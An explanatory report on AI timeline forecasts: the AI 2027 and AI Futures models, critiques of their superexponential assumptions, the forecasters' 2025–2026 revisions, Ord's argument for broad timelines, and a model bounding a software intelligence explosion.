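Lifland changed this in a revision dated 7 May 2025, which appeared on the website in June. The revision draws *d* from a distribution and lets acceleration begin later. Only 25% of runs are superexponential from the start, and the chance of switching rises as the horizon grows, until about 90% of runs have switched. A run that grows exponentially up to a one-month horizon and then accelerates has a limit of about 7.6 years instead of 4. More runs have a latest possible date than in April, but that date is later.

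### January 2027 or September 2028

The model makes three more adjustments to turn these durations into dates. It adds about 4 months for making the AI faster and cheaper. It subtracts 1.2 months because companies' internal models are better than the ones they release. It also assumes AI will speed up research on algorithms, from about 1.1 times the 2024 pace at the start to 8.5 times when the superhuman coder arrives. Algorithms account for half of progress, and the other half, computation, doesn't speed up.

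The speedup is spread over whatever distance remains, so at these medians it cuts the time by about 48% whether the requirement is near or far. Starting from April 2025 with Lifland's median inputs:

| Step | Superexponential | Exponential |
|---|---|---|
| 16.3 doublings | 39 months | 77 months |
| Add cost and speed | 43 months | 81 months |
| After the research speedup | 22 months | 43 months |
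| Subtract the internal lead | 21 months | 41 months |
| Arrival | January 2027 | September 2028 |

Requiring an infinite horizon instead of a 10-year one would delay the superexponential date by four months, to May 2027. The choice between the two growth curves has a larger effect, moving the forecast by 20 months.

The label "exponential" is also a little misleading, because AI speeds up research and so the horizon grows faster than exponentially in calendar time even in those runs. The original question, preserved in *Forecasting time to automated superhuman coders*, was only whether doubling times will "speed up, slow, or stay the same". The forecasters later added that the question excludes the automation of research.

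Lifland's full simulation had a median of August 2027, between the two dates. The superexponential runs mostly finish first, but they have only 45% of the weight, so the overall median falls among the faster exponential runs. A few more percentage points of weight on the superexponential curve would have moved the median into the range where the requirement hardly matters.

The May revision moved the median to February 2029 and the 90th percentile from 2039 to 2052. Most of the 18-month change in the median came from modelling diminishing returns to software research, which added 13 months. Letting acceleration begin later added 5 months, and the uncertainty about *d* added 1 month.

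### titotal's critique

In June 2025 a physicist who blogs as titotal published a long criticism of the model, aimed mainly at its superexponential curve. They showed that the date at which the curve reaches infinity does not depend on the starting horizon or the requirement. An AI that could do only a nanosecond of work in 2025 would still reach a requirement of a trillion years before the end of 2029. The formula breaks down after that date, and when titotal calculated the time horizon for 2030, the result was a complex number.

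titotal accepted that a curve can be a good approximation for a few years even if it later goes wrong, but thought the forecasters needed strong evidence for this one and had very little. They doubted that long tasks become easier for AI in the way the forecasters described, because language models learn from examples and there are far more examples of short tasks than of year-long ones. The recent speedup in METR's data might be a one-off gain. Another argument, about the shrinking delay between training a model and releasing it, actually pointed towards slower growth, and the forecasters withdrew it.

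The forecasters gave their only argument for a curve that reaches infinity in a footnote, and they did not fully endorse it. They wrote that superhuman AGI seems like it should have an infinite time horizon. But METR grades AI on its absolute success rate, so the horizon stays finite as long as success keeps falling as tasks get longer.

The historical data can't settle the question either. titotal fitted two faster-than-exponential curves, each with three adjustable numbers, to METR's 11 data points, and they matched almost equally well. By 2030, one curve had reached infinity and the other gave a horizon of a few months. A model with a finite limit and a model without one can therefore look the same until shortly before the limit.

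When titotal ran the forecasters' model backwards, its median superexponential curve fitted the historical horizons poorly. The modeled AI speedup also fell below 1 in earlier years, which would mean that AI had once slowed research down.

titotal later added an objection about the far end of the curve. At median settings, the horizon rises from 1,000 to 10,000 working years in about five weeks. Computing power, training data and staff would barely change in that time, so what would make the AI so much better? The same problem arises well within the range that matters to Lifland. His superexponential curve takes about four weeks to go from a 5-year horizon to the 10-year requirement, before any speedup from AI research.

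### The reply

Lifland and Daniel Kokotajlo answered briefly in the comments, and the forecasters published a full answer in December 2025, *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*. They conceded several errors and paid titotal $500 for finding them. But they moved further from titotal's position on the growth curve, because they now thought they should have given superexponential growth a probability above 45%.

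They argue that people who find an infinite horizon absurd are thinking of tasks' intrinsic difficulty, such as the number of steps. By that measure, some task will always be too hard for a given AI. But METR defines a task's length as the time people take to complete it, so an AI has an infinite horizon if it can complete, often enough, every task that people can complete, however long it takes them. METR's researchers had similarly concluded that if an AGI can do everything expert humans can with a success rate of at least 80%, its 80% horizon is infinite, so the long-term trend must eventually rise faster than any exponential.

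The forecasters consider three ways the success rate of an AI with better long-term planning skills than humans could change as tasks get longer. The rate might rise, because the AI gets more time and computation for longer tasks, or it might fall but level off above 80%. In both cases the 80% horizon is infinite. The rate might also fall below 80% at some enormous task length, which would make the horizon finite. They think this last outcome is substantially less likely but can't rule it out.

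They support this with a thought experiment about human coders who work 100 times faster than normal. Suppose a person has a 2% chance of completing a very long task. A coder with time for 100 independent attempts, who can tell when one has worked, would succeed with probability 1 − 0.98^100, or 87%. But this argument requires the 2% chance to hold at every task length. If the chance per attempt keeps falling towards zero as tasks get longer, 100 attempts eventually stop being enough. Lifland replies that a superintelligence would be more like a coder sped up a million times, who would need only about a 1.6 in a million chance per attempt.

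The other argument in AI 2027 is that later doublings should be quicker because they depend on more closely related skills. Moving from one-minute to two-minute tasks depends mostly on specialised knowledge, while moving from 1,000-year to 2,000-year tasks depends mostly on planning, breaking work into parts and correcting mistakes, which an AI does repeatedly at every level of a long project. Progress on closely related skills should come more suddenly than progress on unrelated ones.

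The forecasters also answered the nanosecond example. They tie the speed of doubling to how capable the AI is, so a lower starting horizon should come with a longer first doubling. A curve that starts at 15 minutes with a 5-month doubling time and *d* at 10% reaches infinity after 50 months. Lowering the start to one millisecond adds about 20 doublings, each longer than the next. The first would take about 40 months, and the curve would reach infinity after about 33 years instead of four.

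That is a good answer about the starting point, but it doesn't change the curve's effect on the requirement, since an AI with a 15-minute horizon still passes every finite horizon within *T*/*d* months. The forecasters would probably say this is correct, because a system that is better than people at tasks of every length has no finite horizon.

They found that a bug in the formula for the research speedup caused much of the poor fit to past data. With the bug corrected, the speedup no longer falls below 1 in the past, and the superexponential curve fits the historical horizons much better. They admitted that the good fit was largely luck, because they hadn't tested it before publishing, and that the exponential curve now fits worse. The correction delays the model's median by 9 months. At Lifland's median inputs, it moves the superexponential date from January to about June 2027 and the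 exponential date from September 2028 to mid-2029 or later.

They agreed with titotal that recent data were weak evidence for acceleration. GPT-5, released in August 2025, had an 80% time horizon of 26 minutes. That implies a doubling time of about 7 months if measured from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's release in February, in line with the long-term trend, or about 4 months if measured from the forecast's publication in April, in line with the faster recent trend.

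### Where the limit falls

The argument from infinite horizons is stronger than titotal allowed, but it doesn't establish when the curve reaches infinity. METR concludes only that if someone develops AGI, the curve becomes vertical at that date. The forecasters get a date from *T*/*d*, which extrapolates a constant 10% decline from the doubling time in 2025. A curve that stayed close to exponential until 2045 and then shot up would satisfy the argument equally well. The forecasters acknowledge that growth could stay nearly exponential until shortly before the limit, but think it more likely that the acceleration would become noticeable earlier.

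Lifland tested the constant decline against his intuition. He estimated how hard doublings are at different lengths, without knowing what his answers would imply for *d*. Comparing the step from 1 to 4 hours with the step from 1 to 4 weeks implied a decline of about 7% per doubling, and comparing weeks with years implied about 30%. If the decline were 7% up to a one-week horizon and 30% after it, the curve would reach infinity after about 37 months instead of 47. His estimates therefore suggest slower acceleration now but an earlier limit. He thought 30% fitted the past badly and looked too aggressive. He settled on a median of 8% for the successor model, which raises the limit from 10 to 12.5 times the first doubling time.

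titotal's broader point was that one can tell many stories with the same data. They drew six curves, none of which they endorsed, whose dates for a superhuman coder ran from 2026 to never. The last was an S-curve on which horizons level off at 10 hours. The forecasters liked this exercise and said it would have been at home on their own blog. Their model has no such curve, however. Even in the subexponential runs, the horizon keeps doubling at longer and longer intervals, so it passes every finite requirement eventually. The 10% weight on subexponential growth allows for very late dates, but the probability of never is zero.

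### A benchmark that might stop short, and dates after 2050

Lifland gave more weight to a second model in the same supplement, called benchmarks and gaps. It starts when AI systems master RE-Bench, METR's set of research-engineering tasks, and extends the time horizon only to about a month. It then adds several other gaps, such as working in large codebases or without test results, each with its own estimate in months. These estimates have no upper limit, so the model has no latest possible date even when the horizon grows superexponentially.

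This model did include a chance of "never", though the forecasters didn't call it that. They defined mastery as a score of 1.5, roughly what the best human would achieve. The best AI at the time had scored about 0.6. To estimate when AI would reach 1.5, they fitted an S-curve to past scores, with a ceiling drawn from a normal distribution with mean 2.0 and standard deviation 0.25. In about 2% of draws the ceiling is below 1.5, so the curve never reaches mastery. The forecasters wrote that moving the ceiling by 0.25 shifts the date by only about half a year. As titotal pointed out, that is true only while the ceiling stays above 1.5, and the forecasters later added "within this range" to their claim.

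When titotal fitted the ceiling with software, the result was close to the scores AI systems already had, which would mean that they never master the benchmark. The forecasters defended setting the ceiling by judgement, because METR's estimates and human test-takers' scores showed that much higher scores were possible. That seems right, since it is hard to tell from a few scores on the steep part of an S-curve where it will level off. The fit only informed the simulation, and Lifland replaced it with a log-normal distribution that has 80% of its values between September 2025 and January 2031, which gives a finite date in every run and removes the 2%.

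The April results give an 80% interval for each forecast, and several end at ">2050", including those of Lifland's benchmarks-and-gaps forecast and of the professional forecasters from the company FutureSearch. This is out-of-range probability, since ">2050" could mean 2051, 2500 or never. When Lifland revised the benchmarks-and-gaps model in May, its interval ended at 2095. The published figures don't show whether that was later or earlier than the April value.

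Lifland's overall forecast for a superhuman coder, which allows for influences outside the models, has a median of 2030. Its interval originally ended at 2050, which gave a 90% chance of a superhuman coder by that year. Four days after publication he changed the end to ">2050", which means only that the chance by 2050 is below 90%. The models assume no catastrophe, no deliberate slowdown and no serious supply-chain disruption, so any chance that one of these stops progress for good appears only in the overall forecast, as part of the probability after 2050.

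## The AI Futures Model (2025 and 2026): how the late tail is simulated and adjusted

By December 2025 the forecasters behind AI 2027 had built a new model. The post that introduced it, the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), puts the full automation of coding about 3 to 5 years later than their old model did. A run of the new model can take decades because growth in computation and staff can slow. The forecasters then adjusted the results by judgement, and one of them moved his late dates much further than his median.

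### How a run comes in late

The first milestone in the new model is the Automated Coder, an AI that can replace a company's whole coding staff. Using 5% of the company's computing power, it must keep the project moving as fast as human coders could without AI. This is easier to meet than the standard for AI 2027's superhuman coder, which also had to work 30 times as fast as the company's best engineers.

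The model extends METR's time-horizon trend to the length of task an Automated Coder would have to handle, calculates how much effective compute that takes, and projects when the leading company will have that much. A simulation run gives a late date if the required horizon is long, and the forecasters are very unsure how long it is. Kokotajlo asks whether one month at 80% reliability is enough or whether it takes 100 years, which is about 10 more doublings. A run also gives a late date if each doubling of the horizon needs more effective compute than the one before. One parameter controls how this requirement changes. The forecasters' median setting makes each doubling easier than the last, but users can choose an exponential trend or a slower one.

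The remaining source of delay is slower growth in what companies put into research. The forecasters see a significant chance that growth will slow soon, as companies run into limits on chips, investment, hiring and energy. An invented example shows how this stretches the late end of a forecast. Suppose effective compute grows by 1 OOM in the first year, and compare three assumptions about what happens afterwards:

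| Effective compute still needed | Growth stays at 1 OOM a year | Growth drops to 0.25 OOMs a year after year 5 | Growth falls by 10% every year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 OOMs | year 4 | year 4 | year 5 |
| 6 OOMs | year 6 | year 9 | year 9 |
| 8 OOMs | year 8 | year 17 | year 15 |
| 12 OOMs | year 12 | year 33 | never |

With steady growth, 12 OOMs takes three times as long as 4. If growth drops after year 5, it takes eight times as long, so the same uncertainty about the requirement spreads over many more years. If growth falls by 10% every year, the gains never add up to more than 10 OOMs, and the company never reaches 12. The probability of never in this example comes from an assumption about growth decades from now, rather than being assigned directly.

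At median parameters, the new model gives December 2031 for the superhuman coder, compared with January 2027 in the old one. Of those five years, about one comes from slower projected growth in computation and staff, one from counting the computation that experiments use, two from assuming that AI speeds up research less before the milestone, and one from new estimates of other parameters. Researchers who tied growth in the time horizon to growth in computation found a larger delay. Under OpenAI's projection of its own computation, their model has AI reaching a one-month horizon at 80% reliability 7 years later than a simple extension of the trend would.

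### Runs that never arrive

In their written account, the forecasters give percentiles but not the share of runs that never reach the Automated Coder. They also don't specify whether the percentiles include those runs. With Lifland's parameters, the model's 90th percentile is 2062. If runs that never arrive are included and counted as later than every date, they make up at most 10% of the total. If they are left out, 2062 is the 90th percentile of the successful runs only, and the share of failures could be any size.

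Kokotajlo thinks a model this detailed is appropriate only after a forecaster has asked simpler questions, such as whether AGI is possible and whether serious experts believe in it. He asked these questions before using the model and concluded that AGI within a decade is "a very serious possibility". A forecaster who still gives a 10% chance that AGI is impossible would have to adjust the model's output afterwards, which would lower the chance of an Automated Coder by 2062 from 90% to 81%.

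The forecasters also have little confidence in the model's late dates. Their rule of thumb is that a trend will last about as long as it has lasted so far, and they wouldn't confidently extend this one for 30 years. They still run the simulations into the 2050s and beyond, and accept that reality is more likely to diverge dramatically from the trend the further they extrapolate it. METR's data begin in 2019, so at the end of 2025 the rule implied that the trend would last until about 2032. Lifland's model median is before then, but his 90th percentile is 30 years after.

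### An exponential trend: 2034 or 2030

With Kokotajlo's parameters, the model reaches the Automated Coder in 2029. Switching to a purely exponential trend alone moves the date 5 years later, to 2034. If the exponential trend continues at the faster recent pace of one doubling about every 4 months, the date is 2030. In the AI 2027 model, the same switch moved the date by only 20 months at Lifland's median inputs. The effect is probably larger in the new model because AI speeds up research less there and inputs grow more slowly, so every extra doubling takes longer.

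The size of the shift depends on the other parameters. A reader who set the trend to exponential on the project's website got 2042, probably with Lifland's parameters, which were the default at the time. In another discussion, a commenter gave 2049 for the same setting but thought there might already be evidence against a date that late. If AI speeds up programmers significantly now and didn't before 2025, a model has to reproduce that rise, and a model with very slow growth may not.

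Kokotajlo doubts that his own test is fair. He expects AI to eventually outperform people at tasks of every length, which an exponential trend never allows. Someone who insists on such a trend therefore needs a different definition of the time horizon, and perhaps a different required horizon.

He suggests that a modeller could instead include a sudden jump at an unknown date, with the probability that it has happened rising smoothly over time. Unlike a steady superexponential curve, this would not set a latest possible date. If the jump had a 5% chance of happening each year, there would be a 28% chance that it hadn't happened after 25 years.

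A commenter on the AI Futures Project's blog noted that an AI's success rate usually rises only with the logarithm of the computation it uses on a problem, and eventually stops rising. If that holds for very long tasks, giving an AI more time won't make its horizon infinite.

METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) simplifies the AI Futures Model and makes deliberately conservative assumptions. If computation and algorithms keep improving at current rates, its median date for automating more than 99% of AI research and development is late 2032. The researcher concludes that current trends would probably still produce extremely powerful AI on "medium" timelines without the full coding automation that drives the AI Futures Model. One critic found the simpler model "implausibly confident" in 99% automation before 2040. Much of that confidence may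 come from assuming that current rates continue, since the AI Futures forecasters get many of their late dates by letting growth in the inputs slow down.

### Changing the percentiles by judgement

Lifland adjusts the model's output to produce his own forecast. With his parameters, the model's median for the Automated Coder is late 2030 and its 90th percentile is 2062. His adjusted forecast has a 10th percentile of mid-2027, a median of mid-2032, and a 90th percentile of 2085.

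His main reason is that the model probably contains mistakes he doesn't know about. He made the same kind of adjustment to the AI 2027 model's date for the superhuman coder, moving it from December 2028 to 2030, and now thinks 2030 looks more accurate. His adjustment this time was smaller because the group had tested the new model much more thoroughly. He also worries that the model implicitly assumes progress on training data keeps pace with progress on algorithms. He guesses that modelling data separately would make the dates a bit later, at least if companies can't rely fully on synthetic data.

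These reasons explain the later median better than they explain the 90th percentile of 2085. Lifland added about a year and a half to the median and 23 years to the 90th percentile. Counting from the end of 2025, that makes the median wait about a third longer and the 90th-percentile wait almost two thirds longer. A proportionally larger increase at the 90th percentile makes sense if unknown errors grow with the length of the extrapolation, but neither reason implies a particular number of years. Readers also can't tell how the last 10% is split between arrival after 2085 and never.

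Unknown mistakes could also make a model's dates too late. Lifland relied mainly on one earlier model, which turned out to be too fast. The next mistake the group found, an approximation that ignored the help AI was already giving researchers, would also have made the Automated Coder arrive too early in the simulations. The forecasters replaced it in August 2026.

Kokotajlo kept the model's median and widened the distribution in both directions. He put 9% on "things going crazy" by the end of 2026 and 6% on no AGI even in 2050. He trusts the model more than any other single method, though not very much. His intuition was that the Automated Coder couldn't be more than 5 years away, and he had private information that pointed to earlier dates. But he also thought caution called for somewhat later dates, and he was nervous about relying so heavily on METR's trend.

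He also thought it plausible that current AI systems do not learn continually from experience and that they need far more data than people do. He didn't know whether researchers were a few years from solving these problems or had made only a small fraction of the progress needed, but he thought AI might speed up research dramatically even if neither was solved.

He also thought the trend would more likely than not slow within a year or two. Horizons had been growing faster since 2024, and he attributed this mostly to companies using more computation for reinforcement learning, in which a model improves through trial and error. Companies can't keep increasing that amount at the same pace once it takes up most of their training computation.

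### What the updates of 2026 changed

In January, after news articles covered the forecasters' later dates, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) showed in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* that their medians had moved gradually. They also changed the website's default parameters from Lifland's to Kokotajlo's. A visitor who kept the default settings would then have seen earlier dates, even though neither forecaster had changed his mind.

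Three months after the model's release, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's by a similar amount. This returned Lifland's median to roughly where the model had put it in December, before he added a year and a half for unknown errors. One reason for the update was METR's new version of its time-horizon measurements.

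Kokotajlo also cut the horizon he requires for an Automated Coder from 3 years to 1. This removes about 1.6 doublings, or 6 months if a doubling takes 4 months, so it accounts for less than half of the shift in his median. In a late run, where growth has slowed until a doubling takes 2 years, the same cut brings the Automated Coder forward by more than 3 years.

Kokotajlo argues that the requirement should be shorter because an Automated Coder only has to handle tasks long enough to reach "escape velocity", after which it would improve so quickly that its horizon would always be longer than its next task. A colleague at the AI Futures Project, whose own forecast is later, didn't feel he fully understood this reasoning. He thought the biggest difference between them was intuition, because to Kokotajlo the progress of coding agents seemed to lead to an Automated Coder in 2027 or 2028.

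In August Lifland and colleagues reduced their reliance on time horizons, partly because an Automated Coder might not correspond to any finite horizon. They added two other ways to set the requirement. One extrapolates the leading company's revenue, and the other, which they prefer, extrapolates coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's programmers.

The simple version assumes that uplift minus 1 grows exponentially. Kokotajlo estimated that uplift was 2x, that uplift minus 1 was doubling every 5 months, and that an Automated Coder would correspond to 20x. Uplift minus 1 therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and puts the Automated Coder around May 2028. Raising the requirement to 32x, the full model's median, adds less than 4 months. By contrast, Lifland's 2025 interval for the required horizon spanned about 14 doublings. Measuring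 progress by uplift therefore removes much of the uncertainty about the requirement that had produced late dates.

However, current uplift is hard to measure. Kokotajlo treated 1.04x, the low end of a METR study's results, as something like a lower bound. Starting from 1.04x would add almost 2 years to the date. In a survey, Anthropic employees estimated that uplift at their company was 4x, which he thought was probably biased upwards.

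The full model also assumes away one way that AI might never fully automate coding. It uses an S-shaped curve for the share of coding tasks that AI can do, and the forecasters set the curve's ceiling above 100%. With a ceiling of exactly 100%, the curve would approach full automation without reaching it, and people would always do some important coding tasks better, which the forecasters consider unrealistic. Suppose the share is *A* ÷ (1 + e^−*x*), where *x* measures capability and *A* is the ceiling. The share reaches 100% at *x* = 2.3 if *A* is 1.1, at 4.6 if *A* is 1.01, and at 6.9 if *A* is 1.001. It never reaches 100% if *A* is 1 or less. A forecaster who gave a 10% probability to ceilings of 100% or lower would therefore give at least 10% to AI never fully automating coding.

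Kokotajlo became slightly more confident after August, because the time-horizon, uplift and revenue methods gave him almost the same date. He had also compared actual progress with the AI 2027 scenario and found that an Automated Coder would arrive in mid-2027 if progress continued at 75% of the scenario's pace. The agreement between the three methods is weaker evidence than it looks, at least about late arrival, because they all use the same projections of computation and staff. The group hadn't updated those projections since December, and a mistake in them would affect all three methods.

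Brendan Halstead, who published his own forecast for the first time, thought the model was too confident. He reduced its probability of arrival by January 2030 from 70% to 60%, and by January 2035 from nearly 90% to 80%. This roughly doubled the probability of arrival after 2035. Adding an 11% to 14% probability of "never" would have had a similar effect, although he didn't describe his change that way. His reasons included unknown errors and the possibility that making AI reliable and trustworthy would hold back automation. He also listed evidence for earlier dates, such as higher spending on data centres than the model assumed.

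Halstead used clipping for the next stage, which runs from an Automated Coder to "top-expert-dominating AI" (TED-AI), an AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. He gave this stage a maximum length in each simulated run, equally likely to be 2 years, 5 years, 10 years or unlimited, and moved any later arrival back to that maximum. If 20% of runs would otherwise never get from an Automated Coder to TED-AI, three quarters of them would now do so within ten years of the Automated Coder, and 5% of all runs would still never do so.

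He did this because the model leaves out AI that automates hardware design and production, which he thinks would make a stage longer than 5 years quite unlikely. His limits are milder than that reason suggests, because half of the runs that would have taken more than 5 years still do.

The August update also changed what the percentiles mean. The forecasts now assume that AI develops as fast as is technically feasible, without government intervention to slow it down. The group's earlier documents implied that the forecasts allowed for such slowdowns, but some of the forecasters had assumed there would be none. A reader who wants the real-world probability that a milestone arrives by a given date therefore has to adjust the 2026 percentiles for possible slowdowns, including the chance that regulation or a deliberate pause delays AI by decades.

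The next update, in November, was titled *Q3.5 Timelines Update: Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All*, according to the AI Futures Project's feed. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz agreed with the direction of the change but not its size. In *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), he put the chance that an AI will be able to fully automate AI research in 2027 below 50%, "but not so far under 50%". He worried that some people now treated superintelligence in 2027 as the baseline rather than a possibility.

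### Planning for a wide range of dates

The philosopher Toby Ord argued in 2026 that most people should have "broad timelines" rather than short or long ones. He thinks experts disagree too much to justify a narrow range, which would give very little chance to well-informed peers being right. Individual experts' distributions are also wide. Kokotajlo, who is known for short timelines, had a distribution for TED-AI that peaked in 2028 but gave only a 27% chance of arrival by then. Its median was 2030, and its 80% interval ran from 2027 to after 2050.

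That interval leaves more than 10% after 2050, compared with the 6% Kokotajlo gave in December to "no AGI", a term his group uses loosely. The tail is even longer for superintelligence. A reader of Ord's post noted that Kokotajlo's 90th percentile for it was 2195 and Lifland's was 2165. Kokotajlo's was later even though his medians were earlier.

Ord converts Kokotajlo's TED-AI distribution into US presidential terms, with 28% on the current term, 35% on the next, 13% on the one after that and 24% on later ones. He argues that it would be a mistake to plan only for the most likely term, or to pick a preferred date because experts consider it credible. He also argues that governments can't wait for the uncertainty to clear, since it probably won't until the events are under way, and he wants them to prepare more for early arrival. He thinks people who already work on AI risk may be neglecting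 projects that take five years or more, such as founding organisations or training researchers.

His distribution has a median of 2038 and an 80% interval from 3 to 100 years away. He defines transformative AI as AI that could take over the world if misaligned and is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress, and he sees about a 1 in 5 chance of it within five years. A book that needs five years to have an effect would therefore keep about 80% of its value. This calculation counts the book as a success whether transformative AI arrives later or never. A book meant to prepare people for transformative AI is also wasted if it never comes, but his interval leaves only 10% beyond a century, so the figure would fall to 70% at worst.

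One commenter accepted much of this but thought most people should still focus on early arrival, because fewer people work on the problem now, it is easier to plan for a world like the present one, and early arrival is probably more dangerous. Work aimed at early dates also tends to stay useful if AI comes late, while work aimed at late dates is less likely to help if AI comes early. This commenter gave about a 25% chance that AI research would be fully automated within two and a half years and 50% within five, which implies a 50% chance that Ord's five-year book would come too late.

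Another reader agreed with broad timelines but disputed that people already prepare enough for early arrival. A lot of research on problems other than alignment (making AI pursue the goals its developers intend) assumes there will be decades to apply the results. In reply to a separate question about how to explain a distribution to friends and policymakers, Ord suggested saying that "Leading AI forecasters can't rule out it happening before 2030" and that they think it will probably happen before 2040.

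## The limits of software progress (2025): an upper bound on an intelligence explosion

AI 2027 and the AI Futures Model estimate when AI will be able to take over building AI. How much AI improves after that depends partly on how much room for improvement is left. In Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (March 2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson argued that AI doing its own research could dramatically speed up progress through better software, without new chips. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), also from Forethought, Davidson and Tom Houlden then estimated how large this burst of progress would be.

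The paper estimates how many years of AI progress, at the pace of 2020 to 2024, would fit into one year if AI did all the research and the amount of computation stayed fixed. It gives about a 60% chance of 3 years or more and about a 20% chance of 10 years or more. Software can't improve forever, so the model needs an upper bound. The paper allows at most 16 orders of magnitude of improvement after AI takes over the research, a figure that rests largely on guesses.

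### The model

The model starts when a company can replace each of its researchers with 30 equally capable AI systems, each thinking 30 times as fast as a person. Better software then makes these AI researchers more numerous or more capable, and they improve the software further.

"Software" here means everything except computation, including algorithms and training data. Davidson and Houlden count an improvement as one doubling of software if it is as useful as running twice as many copies of the AI on the same computers. They assume that software has recently doubled every 3 months and accounts for half of AI progress, with growth in computation accounting for the other half. A year of overall progress therefore equals eight doublings of software.

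| Input | Meaning | Low | Median | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial speed-up | How much faster software improves once AI does the research | 2x | 8x | 32x |
| Returns to research, *r* | How many times software doubles when total research effort doubles | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| Returns to parallel labour, *p* | How many times the pace doubles if the number of researchers doubles overnight | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
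| Distance to effective limits | How far software can still improve | 6 OOMs | 11 OOMs | 16 OOMs |

The simulation draws the first three inputs from log-uniform distributions, so the initial speed-up is as likely to fall between 2x and 8x as between 8x and 32x. It draws the distance uniformly from 6 to 16 OOMs, which is the same as a log-uniform distribution over the efficiency gain.

The estimates of the initial speed-up come mostly from surveys of AI researchers, which gave figures between 10x and 28x, and from a simple calculation. Having 30 times as many researchers multiplies the pace by 30^0.3, or 2.8, because people working in parallel duplicate some of each other's work. Thinking 30 times as fast multiplies it by 30^0.5, or 5.5, for a combined speed-up of 15x. Davidson and Houlden chose a lower median of 8x because weaker AI systems would probably have already found the easiest improvements.

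In each step of a run, software doubles once. The first doubling takes 3 months divided by the initial speed-up, which is 11 days at the median. After that:

next doubling time = current doubling time × 2^(*p* × (1/*r* − 1))

When *r* is exactly 1, every doubling takes the same time. When *r* is above 1, each doubling is faster than the last, because the improved software adds more research effort than the next doubling requires. When *r* is below 1, each doubling is slower.

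If *r* stayed constant at a value above 1, a run would reach infinitely good software in a finite time. To prevent this, the model lowers *r* by the same amount after every doubling, so that *r* reaches zero at the effective limit, where the next doubling would take forever.

### A run above 1 and a run below 1

Suppose the speed-up is 8x, *p* is 0.3 and the limit is 11 OOMs away. Effective compute has recently grown about tenfold a year, so the paper treats 11 OOMs as 11 years of progress, or 88 doublings of software.

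If *r* starts at 2, each doubling initially takes about 10% less time than the one before, the same rate of acceleration as in AI 2027's superexponential runs. Without a limit, software would become infinitely good after about 3.8 months. With the limit, *r* falls to 1 after 44 doublings, and progress slows after that. The run reaches that halfway point, 5.5 years of progress, in a little over 4 months. After one year it has made about 9.5 years of progress, and it takes about four years in total to reach 10.

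If *r* starts at 0.7, each doubling initially takes 9% longer than the one before. In its first year, the run makes about 1.8 years of progress with a limit and about 1.9 without one.

| Distance to the limit | Progress in the first year, *r* starting at 2 | Progress in the first year, *r* starting at 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| 6 OOMs | 5.5 years | 1.7 years |
| 11 OOMs | 9.5 years | 1.8 years |
| 16 OOMs | 13.6 years | 1.8 years |
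| No limit | infinite, after 3.8 months | 1.9 years |

The limit therefore has a large effect on runs that accelerate and almost none on runs that slow down. In the accelerating run, the first year's progress covers 85% to 92% of the distance to the limit, whatever limit the modeller set.

### How the range of 6 to 16 OOMs was built

Davidson and Houlden estimate the distance in two parts. A person's brain performs about 10^24 FLOP in 30 years of learning, the figure behind Cotra's Lifetime hypothesis. They assume that training the first AI able to automate AI research takes 10^28 FLOP, and that the AI then does as much useful research per FLOP as a human expert. On those assumptions, human learning is 4 OOMs more efficient than the AI's training. They widen this to a range of 2 to 6 OOMs because both figures are uncertain.

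They then ask how much more efficient than a human brain a learner could be, and list seven sources of improvement.

| Source of improvement beyond human learning | Estimated gain | In OOMs |
|---|---|---|
| Training on far more data than a person sees in a lifetime | 10x to 100,000x | 1 to 5 |
| Spending all the time on relevant material | at least 3x to 10x | 0.5 to 1 |
| Better-quality material | 3x to 300x | 0.5 to 2.5 |
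| Escaping the brain's physical constraints | 3x to 100x | 0.5 to 2 |
| Combining the best of human variation | 3x to 10x | 0.5 to 1 |
| Fundamentally better learning algorithms | 3x to 30x | 0.5 to 1.5 |
| Better coordination between copies | 3x to 10x | 0.5 to 1 |
| Total | | 4 to 14 |

The largest entry comes from the rule that language models learn most efficiently from about 20 tokens (pieces of text) per parameter. The brain has perhaps 10^14 connections but takes in only about 10^9 data points in 30 years, at one a second. Nobody knows whether the rule applies to brains, but if it does, a smaller network trained on much more data could match a brain while using about 4.5 OOMs less computation.

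Davidson and Houlden thought the upper end of the total looked extremely high and suspected that some of the seven gains overlapped, so they lowered it to 10 OOMs. Adding the 2 to 6 OOMs below the human level gives 6 to 16 OOMs.

The first published version gave the total as 4 to 12 OOMs. In a LessWrong comment on *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, Lukas Finnveden added up the high ends of the ranges and got 14. Davidson corrected the sum but left 10 in the model, so the reduction for double counting grew from 2 OOMs to 4 without any new argument for it. The reduction also lowers the average. Drawing each of the seven gains independently from its range gives an average total of 9 OOMs, with about a quarter of totals above 10, while an even spread from 4 to 10 averages 7. Overlap between the gains could justify a lower average, but nobody estimated how much overlap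 there is.

Data accounts for up to 8.5 of the 14 OOMs, and another LessWrong commenter asked where AI researchers would get it. Much past progress came from using text people had already written, which developers can use up only once. Davidson agreed that neglecting data was one of the model's biggest weaknesses, but thought AI researchers might create training material better suited to real tasks than the internet is.

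The limit also applies only to software. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) estimates that software could improve by about 13 OOMs before reaching physical limits, which is above the middle of the model's range. It estimates a further gain of about 6 OOMs from better chip technology and 5 from making more chips. An explosion could therefore continue through hardware after software gains ran out, although designing chips and building factories takes longer.

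### Results and sensitivity tests

| Years of progress | Within one year | Within four months |
|---|---|---|
| 3 or more | 57% | 41% |
| 10 or more | 18% | 12% |

Davidson and Houlden say readers should take at most one significant figure seriously. Three years of progress is roughly the difference between GPT-2 and GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT. They estimate a roughly 20% chance that the explosion would be faster than the median scenario in AI 2027.

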